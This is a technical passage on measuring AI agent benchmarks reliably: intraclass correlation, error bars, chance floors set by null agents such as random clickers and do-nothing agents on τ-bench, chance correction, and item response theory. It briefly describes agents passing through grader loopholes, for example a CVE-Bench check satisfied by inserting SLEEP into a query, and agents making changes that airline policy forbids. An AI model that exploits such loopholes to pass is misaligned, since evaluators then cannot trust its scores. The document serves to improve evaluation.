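ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance between runs of the same task)

Mustahsan and colleagues proposed reporting it alongside accuracy. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of the 165 validation questions in GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks with short answers and three levels of difficulty. They also ran eight agents 64 times on 50 questions from FRAMES, where the answer combines facts from several documents. The tests date from 2025, so the results are a poor guide to current agents, but few studies have repeated agent tasks so often.

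They read a high ICC as a sign of consistent behaviour. To check this, the last column of the table gives the chance that two runs of the same question have the same verdict. This chance is one minus twice the variance between runs, calculated from the published ICCs and variances.

| GAIA questions | Agent | Accuracy | ICC | Same verdict twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (53) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 84% |
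| Level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 89% |
| Level 2 (86) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 88% |
| Level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 87% |
| Level 3 (26) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 91% |
| Level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 81% |

GPT-4o has the lowest ICC, although its verdicts repeated most often. It failed nearly every level 3 question on nearly every run, so its results varied little between questions or between runs, and most of the variance came from occasional passes. GPT-5's results on level 3 changed more from run to run, but its ICC was higher because the questions also differed much more in difficulty for it. Mustahsan and colleagues mistook this higher ICC for evidence that GPT-5 was more consistent there.

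The ICC therefore measures how much of the variation in one agent's results comes from differences between tasks, not how well the benchmark distinguishes between agents. An agent that always passes the easy tasks and always fails the hard ones has an ICC of 1, regardless of why it passes. The do-nothing agent on τ-bench would also have an ICC of 1, while an agent with the same 99% pass rate on every task would have an ICC of 0.

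This undermines Mustahsan and colleagues' advice to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises. On FRAMES, GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 14 points (77.3% to 63.5%) but had a lower ICC (0.496 compared with 0.735). GPT-5 was somewhat less repeatable, getting the same verdict in two runs on 82% of questions, compared with 87% for GPT-4o. But even with as little run noise as GPT-4o, GPT-5 would have had an ICC of only 0.58, because most of the questions were easy for it and its scores therefore varied less between questions. Whether the 14-point gain would recur on new questions depends on how much the difference between the two agents varies across questions, which neither ICC measures.

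The number of runs also affects the published ICCs. For GPT-4o on level 3, the estimate fell from 0.428 with two runs per question to 0.304 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues attribute this to regression to the mean and advise adding runs until the estimate stabilises. But their formula uses the variance of the questions' averages without subtracting the run noise left in them, which is large when there are few runs. That omission alone would produce estimates of about 0.48, 0.40, 0.35, 0.33, 0.31 and 0.30 as the number of runs doubles from 2 to 64, compared with the published 0.43, 0.38, 0.34, 0.32, 0.31 and 0.30. With the mean-square estimators, more runs would make the estimate more precise without steadily lowering it.

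ICCs for more recent agents also vary widely. Sediqin and colleagues found an ICC of 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the noise concentrated in a minority of tasks. Of the 24 tasks that the agent passed at least once in five runs, it passed only 12 every time. The pass counts that Aggarwal and colleagues give for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld correspond to an ICC of about 0.93. In *RevengeBench* (2026), where agents reconstruct hidden game-playing programs from their behaviour, the ICC was at most 0.41 in three of the games, meaning that scores varied at least about as much between runs as between programs.

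### Error bars for the same tasks and for new ones

Mustahsan and colleagues also give a formula for the standard error of an agent's accuracy μ̂ over n questions with T runs each:

standard error = √( μ̂ (1 − μ̂) / (T × n) )

This formula treats all T × n runs as independent results with the same chance of success. For GPT-4o on level 3, with 26 questions, 64 runs of each and 6.6% accuracy, it gives a standard error of √(0.066 × 0.934 / 1,664), or about 0.6 percentage points. But if the 26 questions are a sample from a larger supply, the variance between them (0.019) adds error that only more questions can reduce. The standard error is then √(0.019 / 26), or about 2.7 points.

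The 95% interval in the paper's own results, 1.0% to 12.2%, matches the larger figure. The formula would give 5.4% to 7.8%.

If the claim concerns only those 26 questions, only run noise matters, and the standard error is about 0.5 points. The formula treats differences between questions as run noise, so its estimate is slightly too large for the same questions and much too small for new ones. It is correct for new questions when each question is run once.

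*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) shows the first of these errors on a larger scale. A small coding agent attempted 128 tasks four times each and succeeded in 103 of 512 runs, then in 97 of 512 in a second session. Over all eight attempts, it never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so only the other 35 had mixed results. The formula gives a standard error of 1.75 points, while a calculation from the variation within tasks gives 1.01. For new tasks of the same kind, the standard error would be about 3 points.

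Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises studies that use the spread between reruns as their only error bar, and names Terminal-Bench as an example. He imagines two models that give the same answers every time they take a test of 100 true-or-false questions, with one getting 50 right and the other 52. Every rerun would repeat the 2-point lead, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse it. The spread between reruns is a sufficient error bar only when the goal is to answer those particular questions, as with a published driving-theory test or a famous open problem. *PhysDesignBench* reports one interval that keeps its 26 tasks fixed and another that also resamples the tasks, so readers can choose the one that fits the claim.

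### Buying tasks or buying runs

Suppose an evaluator can afford a fixed number of runs, B, and wants to estimate an agent's score on tasks of a certain kind. The error variance is

(variance between tasks) / m + (run noise) / B

where m is the number of tasks. The second part is the same however the evaluator divides the runs, so the best plan is to use as many tasks as possible with one run each. Mustahsan and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

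GPT-4o's 1,664 runs on the 26 level 3 questions in GAIA's validation set, 64 per question, gave a standard error of 2.7 points. A single run on each of 104 such questions would have given about 2.4 points with a sixteenth as many runs, but the set has no more questions at this level. With these 26, going from one run per question to four would have reduced the standard error from 4.9 points to 3.4, and no number of runs could reduce it below 2.6.

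New tasks also cost money to write and check. If adding a task costs c times as much as a run, the best number of runs per task is

√( c × (run noise) / (variance between tasks) )

With a cost ratio of ten and GPT-4o's components (0.0435 and 0.018), this gives about five runs per question.

Extra runs help much more when two agents attempt the same tasks. The relevant variance between tasks is then the variance in the difference between their scores, which is small if the same tasks are hard for both. Wang compared this variance with run noise for more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that run noise was usually larger, though on one code-reasoning test it was smaller at low temperature. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, he estimates that two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points for a significant result if each is run once and the analysis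 ignores that they answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over enough runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Wang compared two training runs that began from the same model, using SWE-Bench-Verified. When the scores were paired by question, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96 for significance. Averaging each run's scores over five consecutive training checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. The choice of tasks contributed about a sixth as much to the standard error as run noise did, so averaging over more checkpoints would have helped further.

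This planning requires an estimate of run noise. An evaluator can compute the variance of the total score across reruns, or compute the variance within each task and average it over the tasks. Both estimates are right on average, but in Wang's simulation of 100 tasks and five runs, the variance of the first was about 500 times that of the second. The second method works only if the tasks vary independently, which a shared training seed, for example, would prevent.

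*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recommends running a small pilot that varies everything that will vary in use, including prompt wording, and then spending the main budget on the sources of variance that are largest in the pilot.

### When the agents are the units

The ICC shows how well an evaluation separates agents only if agents are its units. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues calculated it this way in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026). They had agents find and operate published scientific models, for example to estimate the distance of galaxies from images. They varied the language model, the time limit, the information in the instructions and two other settings, which gave 432 configurations, and ran each five times on four tasks.

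On the three tasks where the specialist model was better than the agent's own language model, differences between configurations explained 39.4% of the variance in scores, and differences between repeated runs of the same configuration explained the other 60.6%. Among genuine attempts, the configurations' share was 46.1%. If this share, the intraclass correlation (ICC), is ρ for a single run, the average of k runs has a reliability of kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). Averaging five runs therefore raises reliability from 0.461 to 0.81, and Wiedmann and colleagues consider five runs enough on average to tell configurations apart. These scores cover only runs that finished in time. Across all four tasks, 42% of the combinations of task and configuration finished on some runs but not on others.

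These percentages depend on which agents are compared. Some of the 432 configurations received a full recipe for the task and others received no help, so the differences between them were large. With the same run noise, closely matched agents would have a much lower ICC. Agents that fail everywhere pose another problem because they show almost no variation between training seeds, as *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) notes in its breakdown of game-playing agents' variance by task, settings, training seed and episode.

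*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest breakdown of score variance so far. It covers 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Differences in task difficulty accounted for about 33% of the variance, differences between benchmarks for 26%, and lasting differences between models for only 3%. A further 24% was unexplained, and it mixes run noise with the effects of particular combinations of task, model and scaffold because few agents had repeated a task.

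A ranking can be dependable even when real differences make up only 3% of the spread in scores, for the same reason that training seeds mattered in the XLand study. If real differences contribute 3 parts of the variance and noise contributes 24, averaging over 100 shared tasks reduces the noise to 0.24 parts, which gives a reliability of 3 / 3.24, or 0.93. Hardy and colleagues found that rankings of complete agents, scaffold included, had reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99 on the nine benchmarks.

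The rankings of the models themselves were much less reliable, with values from 0.15 to 0.84. A model that does well with one scaffold may do poorly with another, and each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Adding tasks would not fix this, because the new tasks would use the same scaffolds. Even unlimited tasks would raise the reliability by at most 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web, a web browsing benchmark, only from 0.148 to 0.153. The small number of scaffolds also makes the individual estimates rough, but a score obtained with one scaffold is still better evidence about that agent than about the model inside it.

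The same problem arises when a language model does the grading. In simulated data from Kishore's tutorial, a single rating had a reliability of 0.93, where 1 is perfect, when the judge and prompt stayed the same. Treating the choice of judge and prompt as a source of chance variation lowered this to 0.74. Four more runs of the same judge raised it only to 0.78, while four ratings from two judges with two prompts each raised it to 0.88.

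Hardy and colleagues recommend spreading the tasks over several benchmarks to rank models on agent work in general. For the same number of tasks, using all nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. They estimate that about 14 tasks from each benchmark would reach a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for running the full set.

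## How often does an agent without the skill succeed?

To learn whether an agent needed the skill to earn its score, an evaluator has to measure the chance floor, which is the success rate of a null agent (one without the skill) on a given task with a given budget. Reruns and variance components only show how dependable the score is. Most null agents are short scripts that don't use a language model, so they cost little to run compared with the evaluation itself.

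### Measuring the floor

Suppose a benchmark tests whether agents can read an unfamiliar screen. The screen is a grid of 64 × 64 cells, one button covers 20 of the 4,096 cells, and a run passes if any of the agent's 350 clicks lands on the button. The evaluator builds several null agents of rising strength and gives each of them the same 350 clicks:

| Null agent | What it relies on | Passes within 350 clicks |
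|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | nothing | 0% |
| Clicks cells at random | the list of valid actions | 82% |
| Clicks at random but never repeats a miss | its own record of dead ends | 83% |
| Sweeps the grid at regular intervals | the button's size, 4 × 5 cells | 100% |

The sweep clicks every fourth row and every fifth column. The button can't fit between those points, so 192 clicks always suffice.

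The 82% comes from a short calculation. One random click hits the button with probability q = 20 / 4,096, or about 0.49%. All T clicks miss with probability (1 − q)ᵀ, so

chance floor = 1 − (1 − q)ᵀ

A random clicker succeeds 0.5% of the time with one click, 39% with 100 and 82% with 350. A limit of ten clicks would keep its success rate just under 5%. Shrinking the button also lowers the rate, but 350 random clicks would still hit a single-cell button 8% of the time. Repeated runs count towards the click budget too, so if the evaluator reports pass@5 for the agent, the random clicker should also get five runs. With 350 clicks in each, at least one run would succeed 99.98% of the time.

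The formula assumes that q stays the same throughout the run. In many environments it changes, because a wrong click may close a window or use up a resource that a later step needs. Running the null agent in the real environment is therefore safer than relying on the calculation.

Estimating a null agent's success rate also takes many runs. If the agent fails all ten runs, the 95% interval for its success rate (by Wilson's method, a standard choice for small counts) still reaches 28%. After a thousand straight failures, the upper end drops below 0.4%. Each task needs its own estimate and interval, because an average can hide a few tasks that almost any agent passes. A do-nothing agent needs only one run per task if the environment and grader are deterministic.

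### Guessing a whole strategy

Random clicks are independent, but an agent that misreads a screen will often misread it the same way for the whole run. A null agent can imitate this by guessing a strategy once and sticking to it. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, did this for five classic control tasks, in which a small neural network steers a simulated device. For each of three network designs, they drew 10,000 random sets of weights and ran each untrained network for 20 episodes. Other researchers had used the method in 2001 to show that some popular tests of sequence learning were trivial.

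One of the five tasks was CartPole, where the network has to balance a pole on a moving cart. More than 3% of the simplest networks solved it, averaging above 195 out of a possible 200. Oller and colleagues applied the same formula to networks instead of clicks. With a 3% success rate, random guessing takes 33 networks on average to find one that works, and 99 guesses give a 95% chance of at least one success. Oller and colleagues concluded that CartPole was too easy to be a good test of sophisticated learning algorithms, although researchers were still reporting results on it.

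Guessing worked much less well on other tasks. In MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, no network scored high enough to count as solving the task. In a version with finer control of the engine, the best network with two hidden layers solved the task, but the best one without a hidden layer scored zero. The floor therefore depends on how the null agent is built, so a report should describe the agent as well as give its score.

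### Random keypresses in psychology experiments

*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured a floor for language-model agents on ten psychology experiments that an agent completes in a web browser. The composite score runs from 0 to 100, with 15 points for finishing the experiment, 35 for accuracy compared with human participants, and 50 for behaving in ways typical of people, such as taking a gamble more often when its expected value is higher. A null agent that pressed a random valid key on every trial averaged 31.31 over ten completed sessions of each experiment.

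More than half of that, about 16.6 points, is credit for finishing, which the random agent always did. (Two experiments have no accuracy score, so finishing counts for 23 points there.) Much of the rest comes from the grading of typical behaviour. An agent gets full marks for a statistically significant effect and half marks for a weaker one in the right direction. Noise alone often produces an effect in the right direction, and the random agent collected 18% of these marks. Under an alternative rule based on effect size, its share fell to 7%. The tested models lost slightly more than the random agent did under that rule, so their lead narrowed by about two percentage points. The floor therefore depends on the grading rule as well as the task.

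The four inexpensive models that Fernandez and colleagues tested averaged between 26.4 and 58.6. The lowest-scoring model was below the floor, largely because it abandoned many of the experiments. All four scored below the floor on one experiment, in which the agent harvests a patch that yields less and less and has to decide when to leave for a fresh one. The models stayed put on 96% of decisions and earned less than random choice did. A bad habit can therefore make an agent score lower than a null agent.

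An early run of the random agent also exposed criteria that were too easy to meet, and the researchers changed four of them:

- In a game about combining elements to discover new ones, the agent's success rate now has to exceed the highest rate that random play achieved.
- The share of combinations it has not tried before has to exceed the random level as well.
- A third criterion in that game, a preference for elements with many uses, is gone. Random play met it automatically because it used the starting elements so often.
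- In a repeated game of cooperation, an agent once passed by cooperating at all. It now has to cooperate more than half the time after its opponent has cooperated.

After these changes, the random agent met each criterion in at most two of its ten sessions. Two out of ten is still compatible with a true rate from 6% to 51%, so more sessions would have been worthwhile. Budgets also differed in the element game, where the random agent made 80 attempts and the models could make up to 200. Giving the random agent the longer budget could even have lowered its success rate on some criteria, because random play tends to repeat more combinations as it goes on.

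### Doing nothing for airline customers

The do-nothing agent passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, or 38%. The benchmark's grader compares the database after the conversation with the correct final state, and on some tasks it also checks the agent's messages for required text. In several tasks the customer wants something that the airline's policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The correct response leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that never replies also passes if the task requires no text.

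*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports a much lower floor of 6% for the benchmark's retail tasks. It also tested an agent that outputs the entire database, which passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. The database is bound to contain required text as short as "4".

Real agents often do worse than an agent that does nothing. On *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard run at Princeton University, 13 of the 26 entries score below the 38% that an agent can get by doing nothing, and the best reach 56%. The lowest entry passed 5 tasks (10%), so it failed at least 14 of the 19 tasks that a do-nothing agent passes, presumably because it made changes that it should have refused to make.

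Several groups have since revised the benchmark, mostly to fix other faults. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) corrected wrong answer keys and vague instructions, which had limited even a perfect agent to about 70% on the airline tasks. In March 2026 Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, included fixes from outside audits in a new release. According to its announcement, *τ³-Bench*, the fixes corrected expected actions and tightened the evaluation criteria.

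An agent that does nothing can still pass many of the airline tasks. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, ran an empty attempt on every airline and banking task in τ²-bench, the benchmark's second version, and it received full marks on 23 airline tasks. Sierra had introduced the banking tasks together with the fixes, so this was probably the repaired version. The airline set still has 50 tasks, so the floor is 46%, higher than before. The repairs may have contributed, because correcting an answer key from "grant the request" to "refuse it" also makes doing nothing correct. The tasks require little action in any case. According to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the reference solutions to all 50 make only 49 database changes in total.

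Such a high floor is unusual among the benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues checked. An agent that did nothing failed all 72 tasks they could test from Terminal-Bench 4.0 and TB-Science, a scientific counterpart, because these tasks require the agent to produce a file or a working program.

A grader that rejects empty attempts can still accept wrong solutions. Zhang and colleagues also took correct solutions and removed one step or slightly changed one value. On 33 of the 146 airline and banking tasks, the grader rejected the empty attempt but accepted at least one of these altered solutions, and on average it rejected only 53% of them. An agent that gets most of such a task right can therefore still pass by luck.

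### Correcting a score for chance

Once the floor is known, it is tempting to subtract it. The usual correction starts from a simple model of the agent. In a share k of its runs the agent uses the skill and always passes. In the other runs it does exactly as well as the null agent, which passes with probability c. Its overall score is then s = k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives

corrected score = (s − c) / (1 − c)

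An agent at the floor scores 0 and a perfect agent scores 1. Zhang and colleagues use Cohen's kappa, a formula of the same form, to measure how much two graders agree beyond chance.

The correction depends on the assumption that an agent either has the skill or behaves like the null agent. This assumption fails on the button panel with arrows. The agent that followed the arrows used its skill in every run, but it passed 70% of runs and the floor was 30%, so its corrected score is 57%. The assumption also fails for agents that score below the floor. The leaderboard entry with 10% on τ-bench gets a corrected score of −45%, which cannot be the share of runs in which it used a skill.

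Dividing by 1 − c also magnifies noise, especially when the floor c is high. If an agent finds the hidden button in 90 of 100 runs, its corrected score is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 44%. The standard error grows from 3 points to 17, so the 95% interval runs from 12% to 77%.

Using a single correction for a whole benchmark causes another problem when floors differ between tasks. For example, half the tasks in a benchmark might have a floor of 60% and the other half a floor of zero, for an average of 30%. Agent A has no skill on the first half and passes 50% of runs on the second. Agent B has considerable skill on the first half and none on the second.

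| | Score where floor is 60% | Score where floor is 0% | Average score | One correction for all | Corrected task by task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 50% | 55% | 36% | 25% |
| Agent B | 88% | 0% | 44% | 20% | 35% |

A single correction using the average floor puts A well ahead, while correcting each task separately puts B ahead. Under the model, a point gained above a 60% floor represents two and a half times as much skill as a point gained above a floor of zero, and the single correction doesn't account for this difference.

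The τ²-bench airline tasks are an extreme case, because the do-nothing floor is 100% on 23 tasks and zero on the other 27. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a page of test results from a service that routes requests to many model providers, lists GPT-5.1's 80.0% as the top score in November 2026. If OpenRouter's version has the same floor, a single correction to the overall score gives (0.80 − 0.46) / 0.54, or 63%. That is right only if the model passed all 23 do-nothing tasks and 17 of the other 27. It could also have passed all 27 and failed ten of the 23 by making changes it should have refused. The corrected score is the same in both cases, and the task-by-task formula divides by zero when the floor is 100%. Reporting the two groups separately avoids both problems.

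### Which null agent is fair?

The floor for the hidden button ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the null agent. Choosing a null agent requires stating clearly which skill the task should test. If the task is meant to show that an agent can read the screen, even the systematic sweep is a fair null agent, because it passes without reading anything. But the sweep already searches efficiently, so if that is the skill being tested, it is a competing agent rather than a null agent.

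A method can make random choices and still have skill. Oller and colleagues object to calling methods "random search" when they try random changes to a network but use the results to decide where to sample next. Such methods learn, so their success is weak evidence that a task is easy. The success of the few lines of code that beat GPT-5 at finding rewards in a hidden tree is also weak evidence, because the code favours promising branches, which is much of what that task was meant to test.

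The floor also depends on what information the null agent has. The sweep relies on knowing the button's size, so it is a fair comparison only if the tested agent could know that too. If the null agent lacks information that every tested agent receives, the floor will look too low.

People will disagree about where skill begins, so the most useful report gives results for several null agents and identifies which ones an agent must beat to support a given claim. Beating random clicking, for example, is a different achievement from beating a systematic sweep. Any set of null agents may still miss an unskilled route that nobody thought to program. Another approach, from item response theory, is to estimate a guessing parameter from the results of weak test-takers.

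### Flagging, repairing and dropping tasks

A workable rule is to flag a task if the interval for any fair null agent's success rate extends above 5%. The cut-off is a convention, and a benchmark that supports high-stakes decisions might use 1%. The rule depends only on how often null agents succeed, so it does not flag a task that is merely easy, meaning one that capable agents nearly always pass but null agents never do.

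Which null agent passes usually shows what is wrong with the evaluation. If doing nothing works, the grader accepts the starting state. If printing everything works, the grader matches text that is too short or too common. If random actions work, the budget or the target is too large. Many benchmarks omit this test. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* notes that the published reports on OSWorld and KernelBench, which tests writing code for graphics processors, give no results for trivial agents.

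Fixing a task that agents can pass without the skill is usually better than removing it. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in websites, used to count one kind of database attack as successful if the command SLEEP appeared in the database's log. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its query, even if the database didn't execute it. This inflated measured performance by 32.5 percentage points until the developers fixed the check.

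After a repair, the evaluator should run the null agents again and then update the old results. If only the grader has changed, the evaluator can regrade saved runs, but a change to the environment or the budget requires new runs. Terminal-Bench gives each task a version number so that its maintainers can tell which runs to reuse, regrade or repeat.

Dropping a task makes sense when no repair would preserve the skill it tests. The decision should apply to every agent, regardless of whose score it changes. Removing tasks for other faults does not necessarily lower the floor. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes a version that keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. It lists wrong answer keys, vague descriptions and impossible requests as reasons for exclusion, but not that an agent can pass by doing nothing.

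Removing tasks can also distort what a benchmark measures. Dropping the 23 airline tasks would remove almost every case in which the right response is to leave the database alone, which would raise the score of an agent that grants every request. A better fix is to pair each forbidden request with a similar one that the policy allows, and to count a pass only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that does nothing or grants every request would then fail every pair.

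## Can a guessing parameter be fitted to interactive tasks?

Item response theory (IRT), the statistical method behind many school and admissions tests, predicts each result from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. Some IRT models include a guessing parameter, which is the success rate of test-takers with very little ability. Evaluators could in principle estimate this parameter from ordinary benchmark results, without programming null agents, but those results rarely include enough weak agents. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for interactive agent tasks. Measuring the floor with null agents and putting that value into the IRT model is more practical.

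### From one parameter to four

All the models below use the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The simplest, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty b:

P = σ(θ − b)

Ability and difficulty share one scale. An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half its runs, and each further unit of ability multiplies its odds of passing by about 2.7. If all agents attempt the same tasks, an agent's estimated ability depends only on how many it passes, so a lucky pass on the hardest task counts as much as an earned pass on the easiest.

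The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each task:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

When a is high, the chance of success rises steeply with ability around the task's difficulty, so the task separates agents just below that level from agents just above it. When a is low, ability makes little difference to the result. A negative value means that weaker agents do better, which usually points to a fault in the task.

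In both models, the success rate of ever weaker test-takers approaches zero. That is wrong for multiple-choice questions, where anyone can guess. In 1968 the statistician Allan Birnbaum added a third parameter, c, to allow for this:

P = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b))

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to interpret the formula. The test-taker knows the answer with probability σ(a(θ − b)), and otherwise guesses and is right with probability c. The chance correction rests on the same assumption, except that in this model the share of runs in which an agent uses its skill depends on its ability. The model therefore fails in the same cases as the correction, such as the agent that followed the arrows on the button panel.

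Estimates of c often fall below the rate of blind guessing, because good question writers include wrong answers that attract people who half understand the subject. For this reason, many testing theorists call c a pseudo-chance level instead of a guessing parameter.

A fourth parameter, d, sets an upper limit slightly below one:

P = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

It allows for slips, where a capable test-taker fails an easy item. An agent's slips include crashed tools, timeouts and refusals.

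### What happens if the model leaves out the floor

Suppose a task has a floor of 0.2 and a discrimination of 1, and an agent's ability is three units below the task's difficulty. The agent would pass 4.7% of its runs through skill alone (σ(−3)). The floor raises this to about 24% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.047).

An evaluator who fits the one-parameter model would infer a distance of ln(0.24 / 0.76), or about −1.2 units, from the 24% success rate. The agent would appear 1.8 units closer to the task's level than it is. Even an agent with no ability at all would appear only 1.4 units below the task. Adjusting the task's difficulty doesn't solve the problem, because the size of the error depends on the agent's ability. An agent whose ability matches the task passes 60% of its runs, which makes the task look only 0.4 units too easy.

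A floor also makes each result less informative. Testing theorists measure the precision that an item contributes by its information, which is the squared slope of its success curve divided by the variance of a single result. The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total information. A floor flattens the curve and, for weak agents, makes the results noisier. Peh and colleagues show that it multiplies the item's information by

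1 − c / P

For example, take a = 1, c = 0.25 and an agent two units below the task's difficulty. Without the floor, the agent would pass 11.9% of runs and the information would be 0.105. With the floor, it passes 33.9%, and the information falls to 0.105 × (1 − 0.25 / 0.339), or about 0.028. The evaluator therefore needs almost four such tasks to learn as much about this agent as from one task without a floor.

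The loss is smaller for stronger agents. When an agent's ability equals the task's difficulty, the share that remains is (1 − c) / (1 + c). This is 60% for a floor of 0.25, but only 10% for the hidden button, where random clicking sets a floor of 0.82.

### Why ordinary results rarely settle the floor

*Sequential Estimation in Item Calibration with A Two-Stage Design* (2012) notes that estimating each of the three parameters calls for test-takers at different ability levels. Agents with ability near the task's difficulty show where the curve rises and how steeply, but only agents far below that level show where it levels out.

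Without such weak agents, a and b can compensate for the wrong value of c. The table compares a task with a floor of 0.25 (a = 1.5, b = 1) with a task that has no floor (a = 1.2, b = 0.45):

| Agent's ability | Success with a floor of 0.25 | Success with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96% | 96% |
| 2 | 86% | 87% |
| 1 | 63% | 66% |
| 0 | 39% | 37% |
| −3 | 25% | 2% |

For the four stronger agents, the two curves differ by at most about 3.4 percentage points. Even if the evaluator knew everything else, they would need about 1,600 runs of the agent with ability 1 to tell the curves apart. About twenty runs of the weak agent would be enough, because one curve predicts five passes and the other fewer than one.

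Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, demonstrated the problem with 1,000 people's answers to five questions from the Law School Admission Test, each with five options. Choi used a variant of Birnbaum's model in which ability has a fixed lower end. On the easiest question, which 92.4% of people answered correctly, the estimated floor depended almost entirely on the prior, Choi's assumption about c before fitting. A prior centred near one in five gave an estimate of 0.32, and one that treated all values as equally likely gave 0.82. On a question that 71% answered correctly, the estimate stayed between 0.40 and 0.42.

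In Choi's simulations, lengthening the test from 4 questions to 40 did not help, because answers to one question contain no information about the floor of another. Increasing the number of test-takers from 1,000 to 64,000 cut the average effect of the prior from 0.31 to 0.03. Birnbaum's own model was slightly more sensitive to the prior than Choi's variant.

Agent benchmarks have far fewer than a thousand test-takers. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven agents on finding and repairing security flaws in 250 code repositories, with four attempts at each. Fitting a three-parameter model to these results would require estimating 750 task parameters and eleven abilities. If three agents lacked the skill for a task, they would contribute twelve runs to the estimate of its floor. For a floor of 20%, the 95% interval would be about ±23 percentage points,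 even if the evaluator knew which agents lacked the skill.

Related agents further reduce the effective number of test-takers. If ten weak agents use the same model and share its biases, such as trying the leftmost button first, they tend to pass or fail together. The usual fitting methods would treat them as ten independent pieces of evidence about the floor, although together they provide little more evidence than one agent would.

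### The third parameter with thousands of models

Fixed question sets have no shortage of test-takers. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used the answers of more than 3,000 language models to five such sets. Their method chooses each model's next question according to its earlier answers and stops once the ability estimate is precise enough. They compared a two-parameter version with a three-parameter version, and the results under the strictest stopping rule were mixed:

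| Question set | Ability error, three parameters | Ability error, two parameters | Accuracy error, three parameters | Accuracy error, two parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.064 (48 questions) | 0.078 (61) | 2.3 points | 4.9 points |
| ARC | 0.084 (89) | 0.076 (135) | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| HellaSwag | 0.157 (41) | 0.141 (81) | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K | 0.150 (70) | 0.132 (100) | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| WinoGrande | 0.155 (70) | 0.121 (198) | 4.8 | 2.5 |

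The ability error is the average distance between an ability estimate and the estimate based on the full question set, so it measures consistency more than truth. The accuracy error is the average mistake in predicting a model's score on the full set. The three-parameter version was better on both measures only for TruthfulQA. On the other benchmarks, the two-parameter version estimated ability slightly better but needed more questions.

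The two-parameter version, which omits c, had its clearest advantage on WinoGrande, although it also used almost three times as many questions. WinoGrande questions have two options, so blind guessing scores 50%, and c should help most there if it mainly captures guessing. On GSM8K, where models write out a numerical answer and guessing hardly helps, the two versions were close.

Li and colleagues had data from more than 3,000 models, enough to fit the third parameter, c, but they warn against interpreting it as literal guessing by language models. It may also reflect memorised answers, a preference for certain options or the wording of the prompt. They excluded the weakest models, those below the 0.1st percentile, because results close to zero made the three-parameter estimates unstable.

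### A floor that depends on the agent and its budget

On a multiple-choice test, the number of options limits what blind guessing can achieve, and that number is the same for everyone. An interactive task has no such fixed number. The floor for the hidden button, for example, rises with the number of clicks, so no single value of c would be right for a leaderboard that mixed results from several click budgets.

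When the floor follows a known formula, the evaluator can put that formula into the model. For the button, c = 1 − (1 − q)ᵀ, where T is the number of clicks and q is the chance that one random click hits. But tools can change q. If an agent has a tool that lists everything clickable on the screen, a random choice from that list is far more likely to succeed than a random click.

Agents with the same low ability can also explore differently: one may repeat its failed attempts, another may search systematically, and a third may give up at once. The three-parameter model gives them all the same floor, so any difference between them affects the estimates of their ability.

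On some tasks, success even falls before it rises with ability. On the airline tasks where the right response is to change nothing, an agent with a little skill may pass less often than one that never acts, because it can make the change the customer wants without noticing that the policy forbids it. A more capable agent notices and passes. None of the logistic models can produce this pattern, because their curves either always rise or always fall with ability. An evaluator might see low or negative discrimination on such a task and mistakenly conclude that the answer key is wrong.

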